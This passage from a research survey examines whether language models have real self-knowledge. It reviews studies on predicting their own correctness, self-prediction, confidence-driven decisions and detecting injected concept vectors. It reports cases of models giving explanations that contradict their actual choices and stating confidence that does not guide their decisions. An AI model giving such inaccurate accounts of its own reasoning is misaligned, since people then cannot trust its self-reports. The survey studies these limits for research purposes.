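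A score of 0 meant that the directions worked no better than random ones, and 1 meant that they worked as well as on the kind of context they were learned from. The three models averaged 0.73, 0.89 and 0.71. Beliefs were no further from hypothetical situations than other kinds of context were from each other. Directions learned from paintings transferred less well than the rest, but those learned from photographs transferred very well to beliefs in Qwen. One possible reason is that the photographs were out of date, like the beliefs, while a painting can show something that was never true.

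These prompts stated the belief outright, for example that Alice believes the flower is green, so the model didn't have to work out what Alice knew. The results support the idea that the model looks up what is true in a painting and what is true according to a person in the same way. They provide little evidence about how a model works out what a person has had the chance to learn.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied how models separate beliefs from reality. A model told that Anna believes the cup is blue, but that the cup is really red, has to store both colours and pick one when questioned. The same directions controlled the stored colour whether the question was about Anna or about reality. But at the end of the question, one set of directions selected Anna's colour and a separate set selected the real one. Removing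 the belief set from OLMo-2-7B cut its accuracy on Anna's belief from 96% to zero, and removing the reality set cut its accuracy on the real colour from 100% to 2%.

"Reality" here means the colour that the prompt gives as real, which is again the reader's view, so this finding doesn't show that the model has separate machinery for self and other. A model could need separate switches for "according to Anna" and "in fact" and still judge Anna's reliability and its own in the same way.

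### Where a step specific to beliefs could remain

Sahin and colleagues say that their results leave open whether models also do something specific to beliefs. They studied only simple stories, and although the components they found aren't specific to belief, others might be. They could also have missed earlier processing, because they patched and steered heads at the very end of the prompt, after the model had read that Alice drove away and that Bob moved the truck. By then the model may already have worked out that Alice missed the move.

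This inference differs between the three tasks. For Alice, the model has to connect what she saw with what she knows. For the photograph, it has to use the order of events, and for the code, the effect of copying a list. Each task could have its own machinery for this inference and pass the result to the same "out of date" heads. The two kinds of evidence would then be consistent, because the later parts of the mechanism would be general and the earlier parts more specialised.

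Qwen2.5-7B does use what a character saw to work out what that character believes. In stories where two people paint a cup different colours and an observer sees only one of them, Steele and colleagues changed which painter the observer saw, and the belief that the model attributed to the observer changed in 99% of cases. When the story stated the belief outright, adding a sentence about who saw what made no difference. Steele and colleagues didn't locate the attention heads responsible. In Prakash and colleagues' stories, the marks for who can see whom appear as early as layer 10 of 80. To test whether this step is specific to minds, the sentence about whether Bob can see Carla could be replaced with one about whether a security camera is pointing at her. If patching activations from the camera sentence into Bob's story had the same effect as patching those from the sentence about Bob, even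 this step would not be specific to minds.

### What this means for self-knowledge

Carruthers's account requires a mindreading faculty that people can also apply to themselves. If Qwen tracks Alice's beliefs with heads that also track Python lists, it may not have such a faculty. Self-other parity could still hold in a weaker form, with the model using the same general process to assess its own answers and other people's, but calling that process mindreading would be misleading.

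If researchers found that the out-of-date heads were also active when a model judged its own answers, they couldn't conclude that the model was using a mechanism specific to minds. They would also need to run the photograph and code tasks. If the same components mattered for Alice's beliefs and the model's self-assessment but not for those two tasks, that would be evidence of a mechanism specific to minds. If they mattered for all four, the model would be reusing general-purpose components.

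This signal also may not help a model much with self-assessment. In all of these tasks, the prompt contains both the old state and the new one, so the model can compare them. When a user asks for the date of a treaty, the model has only what it recalls and no correct date to check it against. It would need some other sign that its answer is unreliable, such as weak recall of the fact. The out-of-date signal might be more useful when a document contradicts something the model learned in training, because the model then has two values to compare.

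None of these studies tested whether a model recognises when it doesn't know something. Prakash and colleagues' prompts told the model to answer "unknown" in some cases, but this meant that a character couldn't know what was in the cup, even though the model had just read what was in it. The nearest thing to a test of stored knowledge is a control that Sahin and colleagues ran on 225 prompts about facts, arithmetic, language and code, to check that steering hadn't damaged the model in general. The model's most likely next word stayed the same on 99% of these prompts when they added the out-of-date signal, and on 91% when they subtracted it. They didn't measure the model's confidence in its answers, or test whether the signal had a different effect on questions it could answer and questions it couldn't.

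## Whether a model's sense of what it knows is more than a sense of difficulty

A model that has low confidence in its answer about an obscure treaty may only be responding to how hard the question is for everybody. Or it may be detecting something about its own recall, such as a failure to recognise the treaty's name. In either case, its confidence could be well calibrated and could separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

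If a model's confidence is only a sense of how hard a question is for anyone, it could use the same estimate to judge whether someone else knows the answer. Self-other parity would then hold, but only because the model had no real self-knowledge. To find self-knowledge, researchers need questions whose general difficulty doesn't predict whether the model knows the answer, such as those that one model can answer and similar models can't.

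### Predicting success before answering

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) used two measures that many later studies have adopted. P(True) is the probability a model gives to "true" when it judges whether its own answer to a question is true. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is a prediction, from the question alone, of how often the model would answer correctly. The researchers added an extra output to the network and trained it to make this prediction. They measured how often the model was right by having it answer each trivia question 30 times.

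In their largest model, P(IK) separated the trivia questions the model usually got right from the others with an AUC of 0.86. After training on trivia alone, it did much worse at predicting success on some other tasks. P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers added a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. Someone who knew nothing about the model would also have expected the article to help, so the rise doesn't show self-knowledge.

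Kadavath and colleagues saw this problem and compared two models, A and B, with the same design but different training text. They used trivia questions that only one of the two could answer.

| Which model could answer | Number of questions | Mean P(IK), model A | Mean P(IK), model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A but not B | 650 | 46.3% | 40.9% |
| B but not A | 826 | 40.8% | 47.7% |

Each model's P(IK) was about six percentage points higher on the questions that only that model could answer. A sense of difficulty common to both models would not produce this pattern. However, each P(IK) was trained on its own model's results, so it could have learned that the model is good at, say, geography and bad at pop music, which an outsider could also learn from those results.

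In a second experiment, the researchers therefore trained both models on the same results. After training, A and B predicted A's successes equally well (both had an AUC of 0.863), but B predicted its own successes better than A did (0.872 against 0.846). Kadavath and colleagues call these results mixed but encouraging. One simple explanation is that each model gains about 0.013 in AUC when predicting itself, and that B is about 0.013 better than A at predicting either model. Without margins of error, we can't rule out that a gain this small is noise.

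### Questions nobody can answer

Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested 20 models on a dataset called SelfAware. They concluded that the models had some capacity for self-knowledge but were considerably worse than people at recognising the limits of what they knew. According to *Abstain-R1* (2026), which uses the same dataset, SelfAware has 2,337 answerable questions and 1,032 that three annotators all judged unanswerable, for example because there was no scientific consensus or because the question was about taste or the future.

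Recognising that nobody can answer a question is useful, but it is knowledge about the question, so the right response is the same for every model, whatever it learned in training. Declining to answer does not always show a lack of knowledge. It is not always a failure of self-assessment either, since a model may not know the answers to some of the "answerable" questions. *Abstain-R1* reports only how often models decline the unanswerable ones, and a model that declined every question would get a perfect score.

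### Recognising a name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a more specific signal, which depends on whether the model recognises a name. They asked two Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

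They then used *sparse autoencoders*, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few directions chosen from a very large set. For each direction, they compared how often it was active on the last token of known and unknown names. They scored each direction by this difference on the one of the four types where it was smallest, and selected the directions with the highest scores. The highest-scoring directions were in the middle layers. In the smaller model, one direction was active for Michael Jordan and the film *12 Angry Men*, and another was active for "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

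When the researchers added the unknown-name direction to the chat version of the smaller Gemma model, it declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. When they removed that direction from the model's weights, it declined far fewer questions. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals slightly and led the model to invent facts about a made-up player, Wilson Brown, whom it had previously said it didn't know. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

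The researchers found these directions in autoencoders trained on the base model, before chat training taught it to decline questions. This suggests that the base model already recognised names and that chat training connected that recognition to refusal. This connection closely resembles the separate route to self-knowledge described earlier, in which a sign of how well recall is going affects what the model says about its own knowledge.

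But the unknown-name direction also reduces the attention that later heads pay to the name, which the model needs to retrieve facts about it. The model may therefore decline because recall has failed, rather than because a monitor has detected that it will fail. To tell these apart, researchers would need to change whether the model says it knows a fact while leaving its recall intact. The steering was also strong, about twice the size of the model's normal activations in those layers, although random directions of the same strength were tested for comparison.

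Recognising a name is also different from knowing a particular fact about it. A model may recognise the Peace of Westphalia and still get its date wrong. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Chi and colleagues that found no internal difference between right answers and mistakes caused by recalling the wrong fact. Tom would make this kind of mistake if he thought of Bobo-Dioulasso when asked for the capital of Burkina Faso.

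Ashuach and colleagues tested how much of the information about whether a model will answer correctly comes from the question's subject. They replaced each question with a sentence listing only its names and nouns, then trained probes to predict from this sentence whether the model would answer the original question correctly. On three sets of factual questions, these probes kept 54% to 75% of the advantage over chance that probes trained on the full questions had. Much of what the probes detect is therefore how familiar the topic is to the model, and topics familiar to one model are often familiar to others.

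### Outsiders that predict just as well

If models mostly sense difficulty, one model should predict another's mistakes about as well as its own. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-70B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen was better at judging both models' answers, probably because it knew more of the material. When they saw only the questions, Llama predicted its own success correctly 77.6% of the time, and Qwen predicted Llama's success correctly 78.2% of the time.

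These accuracy figures are weak evidence about which model has better access. Llama got about 78% of the exam right, so always predicting a correct answer would have been about as accurate as either model. However, Xiao and colleagues did find similar patterns without training and in other model families.

They also built a *generalized correctness model* by training a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on the results of eight models. Given a question, a model's full response and that model's name, it estimates the chance that the response is right. On average, it beat predictors trained on one model each by 2.2 percentage points in accuracy and 0.041 in AUC. Xiao and colleagues conclude that estimating correctness is a skill that carries over between models and doesn't rely on introspection.

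But the predictors trained on one model each were also copies of Qwen3-8B, so nearly all of them were outsiders too, predicting another model's mistakes. The comparison shows that an outsider predicts better after training on many models' mistakes, because different models make similar ones. It doesn't test how well a model would predict its own mistakes with the same training.

Moran and colleagues' *LLM Metacognition*, a blog report from the company Pareto.ai, makes a similar case using models' self-assessments. The researchers asked 19 models whether they could answer reading-test questions without seeing the passage. A single scale of difficulty accounted for 55% of the variation in the replies, and the models differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they answered no. Models that were more confident on average were not significantly more accurate.

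The report argues that real self-knowledge would differ from model to model. But two models that have learned mostly the same facts would give mostly the same replies even if each had perfect self-knowledge. Self-knowledge and a sense of difficulty therefore both predict a shared pattern of replies.

### Questions on which models disagree

The same overlap makes it hard to compare a model with an outsider. Suppose that models A and B each get 50 out of 100 questions right, and that they both succeed or both fail on 80 of them. An outsider who knew all of B's results but had no access to A would predict A's results correctly 80% of the time, with an AUC of 0.80. If A also predicted its own success with an AUC of 0.80, it would appear to have no advantage, even though the outsider would be wrong on all 20 questions where the models differ.

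Ashuach and colleagues used such questions to look for knowledge that only the model itself has. They recorded the activations of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B at the end of each question, before any answer. They trained probes to predict one model's success from its own activations or from another model's. They trained all the probes for a given model on that model's results, so none had better data about its performance. Three datasets tested factual knowledge (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two tested mathematics (MATH and GSM1K).

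On the full test sets, a model's own activations did not consistently predict its success better than other models' activations did. Gemma's had a small advantage in predicting its own success on factual questions, but they were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other models' success, so they may just represent questions better. Any two models both succeeded or both failed on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones.

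The researchers then tested the same probes only on questions where the two models' results differed. On the factual questions, each model's own activations predicted its success better than the best outside source did, and the difference was statistically significant for all three models on all three datasets. They had no advantage in mathematics. The next table comes from a follow-up that added a larger model, Qwen3-32B. It shows the AUC of the probe on a model's own activations minus the AUC of the best probe on another model's activations, averaged over layers.

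| Model predicted | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.023 | +0.034 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.032 | +0.018 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.016 | +0.015 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.000 | +0.022 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

With the stronger outsider included, the advantages for Gemma and Qwen2.5 on Mintaka were no longer significant, but every advantage on TriviaQA and HotpotQA was significant.

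Ashuach and colleagues describe the factual advantage as about 5%. This appears to be a share of the gap between the outside probe's AUC and a perfect score of 1, not five points of AUC. For example, if the outside probe scores 0.50, a gain of 0.034 closes about 7% of the gap. The gains for the three original models range from 0.015 to 0.034, or 3% to 7% of the gap. At the best layer, the gains were larger, from 0.030 to 0.081.

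Even a model's own activations predicted very little on these questions. The published differences and percentages imply AUCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 for the factual datasets, compared with 0.75 or more for Gemma on the full sets. The advantage over probes that read another model's activations may also look larger than it is, because those probes may be misled. The other model's activations contain signs of whether that model will succeed, and on these questions its success always means that the first model fails. But this would only happen if at least some models' activations contained information about their own success beyond a shared sense of difficulty, so it doesn't explain the advantage away.

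The advantage on facts is close to zero in the early layers and becomes reliable from about layer 10 to 15. This is consistent with the signal coming from recall, since models differ in which facts they have stored. Success in mathematics may depend more on the problem itself. But the probes read the activations before the model started calculating, so they could not have detected a model getting stuck halfway through.

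This is close to the test proposed earlier with 100 equally hard geography questions, and on factual questions the result modestly supports a separate route. But the probes show only that the information is there, not that the model uses it when it says whether it knows something. Ferrando and colleagues found a signal that does affect whether a model declines, but they didn't compare it with what another model's activations could reveal. Nobody has shown that a single signal both affects whether a model declines and reveals more about what the model knows than another model's activations could.

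*Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later tested models on naming the word that fits a definition. An outside measure, the average failure rate of five other models on a word, again predicted a model's failure better than any probe on that model's own activations. This is strong evidence that difficulty is the better practical guide to failure. It is weaker evidence against self-knowledge, because the researchers didn't separately analyze the words on which the models disagreed.

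### Correctness or the model's own verdict

A probe that predicts whether a model's answer is correct may instead be detecting whether the model judges it correct. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, points out that when a model gives a right answer, it usually also judges that answer to be right. To separate the two, Lu had four models answer mathematics problems and questions about films, then say whether each answer was correct. The informative cases were those where the model rejected a right answer or endorsed a wrong one.

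Lu found a "correctness" direction in the usual way, by subtracting the average activations for wrong answers from those for right ones. The activations came from the end of each answer, before the model was asked to judge it. When Lu took the direction from one subject and tested it on the other, it ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected, in all eight comparisons. The part of the signal that carried over between subjects therefore seems to follow the model's later verdict.

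These were unusual cases, because Lu kept only answers that the model judged with at least 70% confidence either way, then looked at those where it was mistaken. The results don't show how often ordinary probes go wrong, nor do they directly undermine Ashuach and colleagues' finding, which concerns success on the same kind of question before the model has answered.

The direction for the model's verdict also worked on multiple-choice questions where Lu put each possible answer in the assistant's turn, including answers the model would not have chosen. It may therefore represent a judgement about whatever answer the model is given, as the one-faculty view would predict. A stricter test would attribute the same answers to someone else.

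### What stated confidence tracks

A model's statements about its own knowledge can leave out much of the information it has. In Xia and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" 21 times when the right word was "unilateralism". When told that the word began with *u*, it answered correctly in all 20 attempts. But when the researchers rejected its answer and asked whether the word was on the tip of its tongue, it said it didn't know the word.

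Across models, tip-of-the-tongue reports were no more common for words the model could recognise in a multiple-choice test than for words it couldn't. The models' advance ratings of how likely they were to recognise a word were also close to useless for predicting whether they would name it. The probability they gave to "yes" when asked the same thing predicted naming better than chance. The models therefore had some information about whether they would fail, but their written ratings didn't reflect it.

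In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) proposes that stated confidence instead measures how ready a model is to stand by its answer. The experiment resembles the one in which rats judged a mixture of smells and could then abandon the trial. A model first answers a question and states its confidence. Later, it sees its answer and decides whether to give that answer to a user or say "I don't know".

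Across eight models, stated confidence predicted whether a model would withdraw its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by 0.16 AUC on average. The probabilities that models gave to their answers showed no such difference. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the activations just after the answer, before the model had been told it could withdraw, predicted the later decision with an AUC of about 0.94 and correctness with an AUC of 0.66.

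The difference alone doesn't establish Kumaran's interpretation. If a model declined whenever its confidence fell below some level, its confidence would predict its decisions well even if it were a poor guide to whether the answers were correct. Kumaran therefore took the four models that didn't reason in writing first and removed the part of their stated confidence that the answer probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted decisions (median AUC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49).

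This shows that confidence and decisions share a factor unrelated to whether the answer is right. That factor might be a readiness to commit, as Kumaran thinks, or it could be a mistaken estimate of correctness. A model that overestimates how likely its answer is to be right will both state high confidence and stand by the answer. People do the same, so stated confidence could still be an attempt to estimate correctness.

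Asking a model about something other than its confidence may draw out more of the information it has about its performance. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rate their effort and ability, among other things, after each of 38 tasks. Effort ratings often predicted failure better than confidence ratings did, especially on tasks that required reasoning, while ability and confidence ratings were more useful on tasks that required recall. But an outsider could also estimate effort from the problem or from a long, meandering answer. The study didn't compare the models' ratings with an outsider's, so it can't show whether the models were introspecting.

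The same problem arises in studies of how models act on their confidence. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs* is an interim report on a game in which models can answer a question or pass it to a teammate. It found a correlation of at most 0.32 between choosing to answer a question and having answered it correctly earlier. The report treats this as an upper limit on how much models rely on a sense of what they know, because they can also go by surface cues such as the question's length. Some of the correlation remained after the researchers controlled for several of these cues.

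### Whether confidence drives decisions

If a model's stated confidence guided its decisions, it should become more cautious when mistakes cost more. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this by giving models one point for a right answer, nothing for declining, and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. A model with confidence *c* should answer only if it expects to gain by doing so:

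$$c - (1-c)\lambda \ge 0, \quad\text{which means}\quad c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With a penalty of 1, a model should answer if it is at least 50% confident. With a penalty of 10, it needs about 91%, and with a penalty of 100, about 99%. If a model answers at 76% confidence with a penalty of 10, its expected loss is 1.64 points.

The models hardly changed their behaviour as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100. They kept answering almost everything, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test on which they were often wrong. Their stated confidence hardly changed either, so they often answered when declining was the better choice given that confidence. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

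This is compatible with Kumaran's results, because a model can decline the answers it is least confident about and still fail to decline more of them when the penalty for a wrong answer rises. The procedures also differed, since the models in Kumaran's study reconsidered an answer they had already given. Many of the models Wang and colleagues tested date from 2025, and newer ones may respond better to penalties.

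Wang and colleagues also applied the formula afterward to the confidence the models had stated, and all ten models lost fewer points on the hard exam. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had useful information about their uncertainty and didn't act on it. But at high penalties, all ten still scored below zero with the formula, which is worse than if they had declined every question. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from answering less often, whether or not the models could tell which of their answers were right.

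## Introspective reports compared with reports about another model

A model's report that it would struggle with a question about an obscure treaty may reflect only how hard the question seems. Researchers can check for this with a *third-person control*, which compares a report about oneself with a report about someone else based on the same evidence. Nisbett and Wilson used this control in their work on made-up reasons and found that outside observers guessed the same causes that participants gave for their own behavior.

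Researchers can ask one language model about itself, then ask a second model about the first to see whether it answers just as well. They can also ask the first model about the second, to see whether its answer depends on which model's state the question is about. A model could pass one test and fail the other.

### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, compared how well a model predicts its own behaviour with how well another model predicts it. They asked each model to predict something about its answer to a prompt, such as the answer's second character or whether it would choose the more profitable of two options. The models had to reply without writing out their reasoning. At first they did about as well as always guessing the most common reply, so the researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They trained a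 second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour, then tested both on new sets of prompts.

Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o's predictions of Llama. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama's predictions of GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the advantage can't be due to one model being better overall. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%, even with more examples of Llama's behaviour.

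Llama also learned to predict roughly how often it would give each of several answers, even though its training examples gave only its most likely answer. On one task, training reduced its average error from 23.0 to 8.7, while another model trained on the same behaviour had an average error of 21.3.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models use *self-simulation*. To find the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", a model might internally produce "Fuji" and then pick out the "u". This would explain why models couldn't predict features of long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Self-simulation resembles Gordon's ascent routine. A model could use the same procedure to predict other models, but its predictions would be worse for models less like itself. So the advantage in predicting itself is compatible with self-other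 parity.

Models had no such advantage when predicting whether they would abandon an answer if the user questioned it. Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time.

### Near-copies as outsiders

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that a model may predict itself best just because it resembles itself more than other models do. They therefore included near-copies among the 21 open models they tested, such as versions of OLMo-2 that differ only in the random numbers used to start training.

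One study used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured how much more probability a model assigned to one sentence than the other. The model was then asked about the sentences directly, for example which was better English. If a model uses its own probabilities to answer, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match a near-copy's. But the answers matched the model's own probabilities no better than those of near-copies or other models in the same family. An experiment on choosing the next word also found no advantage for the model's own probabilities.

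This is good evidence that the models weren't using their own probabilities. It is weaker evidence against Binder and colleagues, because the questions were about English rather than the model, and a model could answer them well without using information about its own state. Near-copies also tend to give the same answers, so any self-advantage would be small. Overlapping knowledge has the same effect when one model predicts another's mistakes.

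Binder and colleagues also compared two nearly identical versions of a model on prompts where their answers differed. They took the GPT-4o that they had trained to predict itself and trained it further on 1,000 ordinary answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed some of its answers to other prompts. On those prompts, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour only 21.7% of the time, although nobody had trained it to predict the new behaviour. General similarity between the predicting model and the model it predicts is unlikely to explain this difference, because the old and new versions were very similar to each other. But the extra training may have changed how GPT-4o responded to any question containing such a prompt, including a question about what it would say.

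Models may not need special training to show a self-advantage. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that models without such training predicted their own behaviour better than other models did (*p* = 0.021). In one of their tasks, a model writes ten clues to a secret word and a fresh copy of the model guesses it. Two people with the same associations would do well at this game without any introspection. The researchers compared each model with other widely used models, not with near-copies, so their result doesn't answer Song and colleagues.

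### Explaining one's own decisions

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, compared explanations. A model reads a description of a patient, for example, decides whether the patient has heart disease, and explains why. A second model then predicts what the first would decide about a similar patient, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The researchers scored explanations by the share of the possible improvement that they delivered:

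$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If the second model's accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the score is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. To test whether it matters which model writes the explanation, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference (points) |
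|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The differences, calculated from unrounded scores, are statistically significant in every family. But the outside models' explanations scored 88% to 95% as high as the models' own. So a model that knows only the case and the answer can provide most of what makes an explanation useful here.

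Part of the remaining advantage may come from written reasoning, which a model can draw on when it explains itself and an outsider can't see. The Gemma models don't reason this way, and they had the smallest advantage. The rest could arise because a model has the same associations when it answers and when it explains its answer. A model that strongly associates heart disease with age will tend both to diagnose by age and to mention age in its explanation, without inspecting how it reached the diagnosis. Mayne and colleagues didn't test near-copies of the models, which would probably share such associations.

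Models' explanations of their own choices can also be badly wrong. GPT-5.2 said a car should continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it said the car should swerve into the men, which contradicts that principle.

### Guessing the temperature

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Iulia Comșa and Murray Shanahan of Google DeepMind asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its own sampling temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At a high setting, it wrote about hordes stampeding across flood plains and answered "high". *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* compares this to a person learning they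 have a fever from a thermometer that anyone else could read.

In that paper's tests of four GPT and Gemini models, other models judged a model's temperature as accurately as the model itself did, but neither did better than chance. This shows that the models lack a reliable way to tell their temperature, so their equal accuracy can't show that they use the same method to judge themselves and others.

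Temperature is also an unusual thing to ask a model about, because it takes effect after the network has scored the possible next words. It can affect the network only through the words already chosen, so even a model with excellent access to its own activations might find no other trace of it.

### Injecting a concept

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, instead tested whether models could report a change inside the network. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, he made a vector for a concept such as bread by recording a model's activations after a request to talk about it and subtracting the average activations for other words. He told the model that he could inject thoughts into its mind, added the vector to its residual stream on some trials, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. The prompt is the same with or without an injection, so someone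 who reads only the prompt can't tell whether a thought was injected.

Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, because otherwise it might have noticed the word in its own reply. Injections didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm.

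Naming the injected concept is weaker evidence of introspection than it looks, because the injection makes the model more likely to say the word. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) therefore studied detection and naming separately. They injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, at a range of layers and strengths.

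| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Injections detected, at the best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Concepts named correctly, at the best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The percentages leave out garbled and off-topic replies, which were common at high strengths. There were also few trials without an injection, so Qwen's true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 10%.

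When the models guessed wrong, they tended to name common, pleasant, concrete things. If they could partly tell what the concept was, their wrong guesses should have been related to it. Qwen may guess "apple" because it treats it as a typical word. When asked to name one, it gives "apple" a probability of 97%. Llama gives it a probability of only 0.01%, so it is unclear why Llama also guesses "apple".

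Detection and naming also responded differently to changes in the experiment. When Lederman and Mahowald edited the conversation so that the model appeared to have said the concept word for no reason, naming improved more than detection did. When they stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply, Qwen detected injections almost as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in later layers. Its wrong guesses came about 12 words into a reply on average, while correct ones came later, after about 43 words at one layer. The continuing injection may have needed time to push the model away from "apple".

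Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without reliably detecting what it is. The models may also detect injections more often than they report them. When they denied an injection, their middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than they did without an injection, but later layers suppressed this. Detection may also depend on the kind of disturbance. In Lindsey's experiments, random vectors had to be larger than concept vectors to have any effect, and even then the model detected only 9 out of 100.

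### Asking a steered model about another model

Lederman and Mahowald also asked models about injections into another model. They injected a concept into a model while it read a transcript in which a researcher asks another model whether it detects an injected thought. The transcript ends before the other model replies, so it contains no evidence either way. They asked the model reading the transcript whether the other model had received an injection. For injections at many layers, its answer was yes about as often as when the question was about itself.

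At those layers, a "yes" is poor evidence of self-knowledge. But at some early layers, the models reported injections into themselves much more often. In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald took this gap as evidence that the model has direct access to its own state.

They later realised that the prompt about another model was also much longer, because it included the transcript. So they gave Qwen equally long prompts about itself, which presented the transcript as a conversation between the researcher and "yourself". Qwen's detection rate at early layers fell to about the rate for the other model. The rate was still low when one of these prompts asked whether it detected an injected thought *now*, based on its current internal state. Prompt length, rather than the switch from a present event to a past one, therefore seems to explain much of the original gap.

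They then used a short prompt to ask Qwen to detect thoughts injected into another model, "Chat", a separate participant in the same conversation. Qwen reported injections into Chat far more often than into the model in the transcript, but often still significantly less than into itself. This smaller gap supports direct access, but Lederman and Mahowald are cautious about it because the results depended so much on wording, and because a third participant is unfamiliar to a model trained on conversations between a user and an assistant.

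Injections also led Qwen to make stranger claims. At one setting where it reported injections into itself much more often than into the model in the transcript, it claimed to have the feeling of hands 29% of the time and said that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow 16% of the time. It rarely said yes to plain factual questions, such as whether most spiders have six legs. In the prompts about hands and cows, as in the main one, Qwen was told that something unusual would happen on half of the trials, and an injection seems to make it more likely to say that it happened. But Qwen reported injections into itself more often than it made the claims about hands or the cow, so this bias doesn't explain all of the detections.

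The two kinds of third-person control therefore give different results. The model has information that someone reading only the prompt lacks, because the prompt doesn't reveal that an injection has taken place. But the model often fails to treat this as information about itself. It behaves as if it has a signal that something is wrong and applies that signal to whichever model the question is about.

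### Noticing a disturbance and interpreting it

Such a signal can be simple. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) showed OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences and added a vector to its activations during one of them. They then asked the model during which sentence they had added the vector. This question avoids any bias towards answering "yes". Even before chat training, the model chose the correct sentence 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance.

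But the vector was four times as long as a typical activation, and a simple probe could find where the researchers had added it. Early in training, when the model's answers were still at chance, the probe was right 98.3% of the time. It was right 37.2% of the time even in a network with random weights. The model therefore only had to learn to report a conspicuous trace, though the probe doesn't show that the model used the same trace. Weak recall of a treaty's date may leave a much fainter trace.

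Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a test of introspection should meet two conditions. The model must need privileged access to answer correctly, and its report must come from a representation *about* its state, not just from the state itself. For example, a program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever its activations grew too large would detect many injections without representing anything about itself.

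Aoki and colleagues found that some published tests fail the first condition. In one, a model has to predict how strongly it will favor its stored knowledge, such as that the capital of France is Paris, over a text that says the capital is Rome. A simple classifier predicted this at least as well from the names alone, without the text or any later activations. Other researchers had reported that models could control their own activations, but the models might have done this just by writing sentences with the right meaning. To prevent this, Aoki and colleagues made models repeat the same sentence for 50 turns, with only a score based on their activations to guide them, and found no reliable control.

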